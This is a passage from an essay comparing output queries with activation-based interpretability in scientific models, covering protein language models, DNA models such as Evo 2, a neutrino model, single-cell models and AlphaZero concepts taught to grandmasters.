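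| Share of top predicted contacts that are real | ESM-2, 650M parameters | ESM-2, 3B | ProtT5-XL | ESM-1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical Jacobian | 36.9% | 36.9% | 35.9% | 28.9% |
| Best single head | 39.6% | 34.7% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Average of ten heads | 45.9% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 34.8% |

The attention method beat the Jacobian in all four models, but all four were tested on the same 29 proteins, so this is closer to one result than to four. On an older set of 200 proteins, the attention method did not beat the Jacobian in the smallest ESM-2, and the two methods performed almost equally in the smaller version of a newer model called ESMC. Both methods failed on two models that read the protein chain in only one direction, as GPT-2 reads text. The attention method's advantage in speed is much clearer. On the same hardware, it was about 150 times faster than the Jacobian in a small ESM-2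 and about 1,600 times faster in the 3-billion-parameter version.

The ten labelled proteins complicate the comparison because the Jacobian uses no labels. Thorstenson found that choosing the right heads mattered more than how the tables were combined, so the labels were essential. Ten labelled proteins could also help improve the Jacobian, for instance by making it possible to learn which amino-acid swaps are most informative.

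In a further experiment, Thorstenson separated access to internals from the choice of method by making the same mutations but measuring how much the last layer's activations changed, instead of the logits. The results were almost the same. On the older proteins, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scored 73.2% with activations and 73.3% with logits. The activations contain far more numbers than the 20 logits at each position, but with the same queries they gave no better contact predictions. The gain came from attention tables that already compare every pair of positions, which makes the mutations unnecessary.

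Both methods scored 30 to 36 points lower on the 29 newer proteins than on the older set. The drop may be partly because the newer proteins are harder and partly because the models' training data included relatives of the older ones. More than half the top predictions were wrong on the newer proteins, which are the most like those a scientist would want to learn about.

### Questioning DNA models by mutation

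The same kind of query works on DNA. In *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025) studied 14 models trained to predict each base of a genome (A, C, G or T) from its surroundings. They changed one base at a time to each of the three alternatives and measured how much the odds of every base changed at every other position. They then recorded the largest change for each pair of positions in a square map. Mapping a stretch of 1,000 bases takes 3,001 model runs.

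Different structures in the genome appear as different shapes on the map. A site where a protein binds to DNA appears as a solid block, because every base in it depends on the others. An RNA molecule that folds back on itself appears as a diagonal line, because its bases pair up in reverse order. In 172 transfer RNAs from yeast, the maps recovered the known base pairs almost perfectly. Using gradients, or hiding a base instead of changing it, worked less well.

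A simpler measure, how confidently the same models predict each base, was much worse at finding binding sites. The models predict the bases of a binding site confidently, but they are just as confident about a monotonous run of As and Ts. The maps distinguish the two because changing one base in such a run has little effect on the predictions for the rest. They matched a standard method at finding yeast binding sites, even though that method uses measured binding preferences that had also helped to define the right answers.

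Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also averaged each mutation's effect on all other positions to estimate how much the mutation matters. They compared this score with laboratory measurements of 8,635 mutations in nine human promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The score matched the measurements better than scores based on how well evolution has preserved each base, and about as well as Borzoi, a model trained directly on gene activity. Combining it with Borzoi did better still. On a database of disease-causing mutations, the score had no advantage over the evolutionary scores, perhaps because the people who label those mutations use evolutionary scores.

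The researchers also used the maps to find RNA structures that biologists had not known about, and experiments confirmed them. They could scan whole genomes for diagonal lines without suspecting any particular structure beforehand. But they had to know that a diagonal line means folded RNA, so what they found were new examples of a known kind of structure.

Better queries cannot make up for everything a model lacks. Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, trained a DNA model that compares aligned genomes from many species. From its outputs alone, it identified harmful promoter mutations better than SpeciesLM, the main model behind the dependency maps. Its raw outputs did not distinguish bases that are rare because they are harmful from bases that are rare because the mutations that produce them seldom happen. To separate the two,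 Ye and colleagues compared each prediction with the model's predictions at sites where mutations do no harm. This required outside knowledge of genetics, which someone reading activations would also need.

### Biological features in Evo 2

Many researchers expect to learn more by examining a model's internals. Evo 2 is a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Evo 2's layers. Its paper *Interpreting Evo 2* reports features for coding sequences, for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of a gene, for common protein shapes such as helices, and for DNA that viruses have left in bacteria.

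Every example feature Goodfire gives from Evo 2 matches something biologists had already described, and Goodfire recognised the features by comparing them with existing genome annotations. The examples are good evidence that Evo 2 learned real biology from sequences alone, but they are not yet evidence of the "previously hidden biological knowledge" Goodfire hopes to uncover.

Goodfire also argues that people can prompt a language model towards the behaviour they want, but can't do this with a model that "only speaks nucleotide". This is a fair point about designing new DNA, where Goodfire describes its own attempts to steer Evo 2 through features as early work. It is a less convincing reason to look inside a model for facts, because Tomaz da Silva and colleagues queried similar models with nucleotide sequences. Goodfire doesn't compare its features with such queries.

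*LAMBDA* (2026), a benchmark for finding viral DNA in bacterial genomes, independently tested Evo 2's feature for such DNA. In some genomes the feature switched on cleanly at the viral sections, while in others it was noisy or switched on in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the feature averaged 0.636, and a classifier trained on top of Evo 2 averaged 0.680. The feature therefore had no advantage over ordinary training where labels exist.

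### Unused physics in a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a model whose activations contain more information than its outputs. IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, records flashes of light from particles that neutrinos produce. PolarBERT, a model trained on simulated IceCube events, summarises each event in an activation of 256 numbers. A small final network, called the direction head, uses these numbers to estimate the direction the neutrino came from.

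A sparse autoencoder converted the summary into 1,024 features. One feature activated for bright, low-noise events and separated them from dim, noisy ones with an AUC of 0.91. To rule out simpler explanations, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also compared events with similar brightness, direction and number of light pulses, and the AUC was still 0.79.

The direction head hardly used this feature. Setting it to zero raised the error by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features did (0.024 degrees). Replacing the whole summary with its average moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees.

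The researchers then trained a second small network on the same summary to predict how wrong the direction would be. This network did use the feature, and setting it to zero increased the predicted error by about 36%. The median error in direction was 51.3 degrees across all events, 20.2 degrees for the brightest 20%, and about 3.2 degrees for the 20% that the second network rated most reliable.

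A direction alone doesn't indicate how reliable it is, but the study doesn't show that queries could not have recovered that reliability. Someone could delete a few light pulses at random, run the model again and measure how far its answer moves, since an unreliable direction would probably move more. The study compared its method with simple detector measurements and with other ways of reading the same summary. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues grant that an ordinary network trained to predict the error might do as well, although its workings would be harder to inspect.

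They also say the physics was expected, because bright, clean events should be easier to reconstruct. All the evidence comes from simulated events, so no experiment has yet confirmed that the new network works on real ones.

The study also tested how well sparse autoencoders find properties that researchers haven't specified in advance. A linear probe trained to separate events with large errors from events with small ones had an AUC of 0.925, but no single autoencoder feature passed the researchers' tests for making this distinction. Probes could also recover measures of an event's shape that no single feature captured. An autoencoder may therefore miss properties that a probe trained to detect them would find.

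### Single-cell models

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, searched two models of gene activity in single cells for information biologists want about which genes control which. The models, Geneformer and scGPT, were each trained on about 30 million cells. Kendiukhov extracted more than 107,000 features from all their layers. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched entries in databases of known gene functions and interactions.

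Kendiukhov switched off 50 of Geneformer's well-understood features one at a time. Switching off the typical feature changed the logits of related genes 2.4 times as much as those of other genes.

Kendiukhov then used data from experiments in which biologists had turned down individual genes in living cells. The test covered 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If the model had learned which genes each factor controls, the features for those genes should respond when the factor is turned down. This happened for only 3 of the 48. Training the autoencoder on cells from more tissues raised the number to 5. The models seem to have learned which genes tend to be active together, but little about which genes cause changes in others.

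Kendiukhov concludes that the models themselves lack the information. That is plausible, but the neutrino study shows that a probe can find things a sparse autoencoder misses. The test also examined the models' features rather than their predictions. A natural output query would be to remove a transcription factor from the input and see whether the model's predictions change for the genes that factor controls.

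None of the three cases yet shows that reading activations gave scientists a new fact that experiments confirmed and queries could not have recovered. The Evo 2 and neutrino features matched what experts expected, and the single-cell features mostly failed the one test that could have revealed something experts didn't know.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to find knowledge that people did not already have. They studied AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations.

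They looked for directions in the network's activations that explain why AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another. Suppose the search settles on one line and rejects a second, worse one. Write zₜ⁺ for the activation after t moves of the chosen line and zₜ⁻ for the activation after t moves of the rejected one. A candidate concept is a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t

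Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and making it small leaves most of them at zero. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line. For a plan that works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros meets the constraint trivially, so the search has to exclude it. The search doesn't require anyone to name the concept or label a position.

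To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters to the candidates.

The first was whether another program could learn the concept. For each candidate, they collected positions that showed it and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less.

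The other filter tested for novelty. Activations from AlphaZero's games spread over slightly more dimensions than those from grandmasters' games, 8,269 compared with 7,857 in one late layer. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games described it better than directions from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before solving new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

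| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, but the reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If we treat the 13 concepts as a sample, this pattern of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still reasonable evidence that the grandmasters improved.

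The grandmasters' improvement is weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts. The researchers ran a control on programs using random AlphaZero positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues note that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general, though the researchers consider this less likely with such experienced players. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

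Such ideas are difficult to recognise. In one of the puzzles, the first move makes sense only to someone who has seen the rest of the line. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. The sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced.

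### Did the activations find the right questions?

The grandmasters studied only outputs, namely positions and the moves AlphaZero would play in them. Anyone able to run AlphaZero on the same positions could have produced the same lessons. The activations helped to choose those positions from among far more than anyone could study.

This suggests that activations have a modest but useful role in helping researchers choose which queries to ask. Using them this way would also help with the other two difficulties, because several positions that share a direction are easier to learn from than one baffling move, and players can test the resulting advice in games.

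However, much of the selection in this study did not need activations. The researchers found their starting positions by comparing the moves of two versions of AlphaZero, which are outputs. The filter that removed 97.6% of the candidates also compared moves. Programs trained on the concept positions also improved more on random positions than programs trained on random positions did, so the concept positions may have been more instructive in general.

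A direct test would give some grandmasters positions chosen using the network's activations and others positions chosen from its outputs alone, such as those where its first guess differs most from the move it chooses after searching. If both groups improved equally, the concept vectors would have added nothing to the teaching. The study shows that people can learn from a system stronger than they are, but until someone runs this test, we won't know how much of that learning depends on access to the system's activations.

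### How much is there that nobody can name?

A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the AlphaZero study with researcher Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods, which need no labels, should keep working on systems that surpass humans. But people still have to interpret the directions these methods find. Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what united the puzzles for one of their concepts, and described their own explanations as incomplete.

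There is good reason to think that models contain a lot their users have not noticed. The neutrino model's direction head is most sensitive to one direction in the summary, and that direction matches none of the physical quantities the researchers tried. Nearly half of Geneformer's features match nothing in the databases. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could read human ideas, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in the deeper layers, which matter more for its strong play.

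However, a feature without a name is not necessarily knowledge about the world. In the neutrino model, one feature that rises with brightness was essential to the direction head, but moving it up or down made the predicted directions worse, so the head was not using it as a measure of brightness. The feature seems to keep the summary in a form the head can use, in which case a physicist would learn nothing about neutrinos from it. Similarly, a human idea may fade from the deeper layers of a chess model because the model has replaced it with a better one, or because the model has already used it to choose a move and no longer needs it.

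The opposite view is that people mostly find in activations what they already knew. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) supports this view, since it showed that many human chess concepts could be read from a network trained without human games. The features found in Evo 2 support it too. But the way researchers check features partly produces this result. They accept a feature as real when it matches an annotation, a database or a measured quantity, so anything new fails the check or goes unreported. We would expect few new discoveries from this procedure even if the activations were full of them.

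Researchers could avoid this trap by using an unnamed feature to make a prediction and testing it outside the model. If a feature switches on at a known binding site and also at 50 places where nobody has looked, a laboratory can examine those places, along with 50 others chosen at random or by output queries. Biologists did something similar with the dependency maps, which predicted RNA structures that experiments then confirmed, although those predictions came from the model's outputs.
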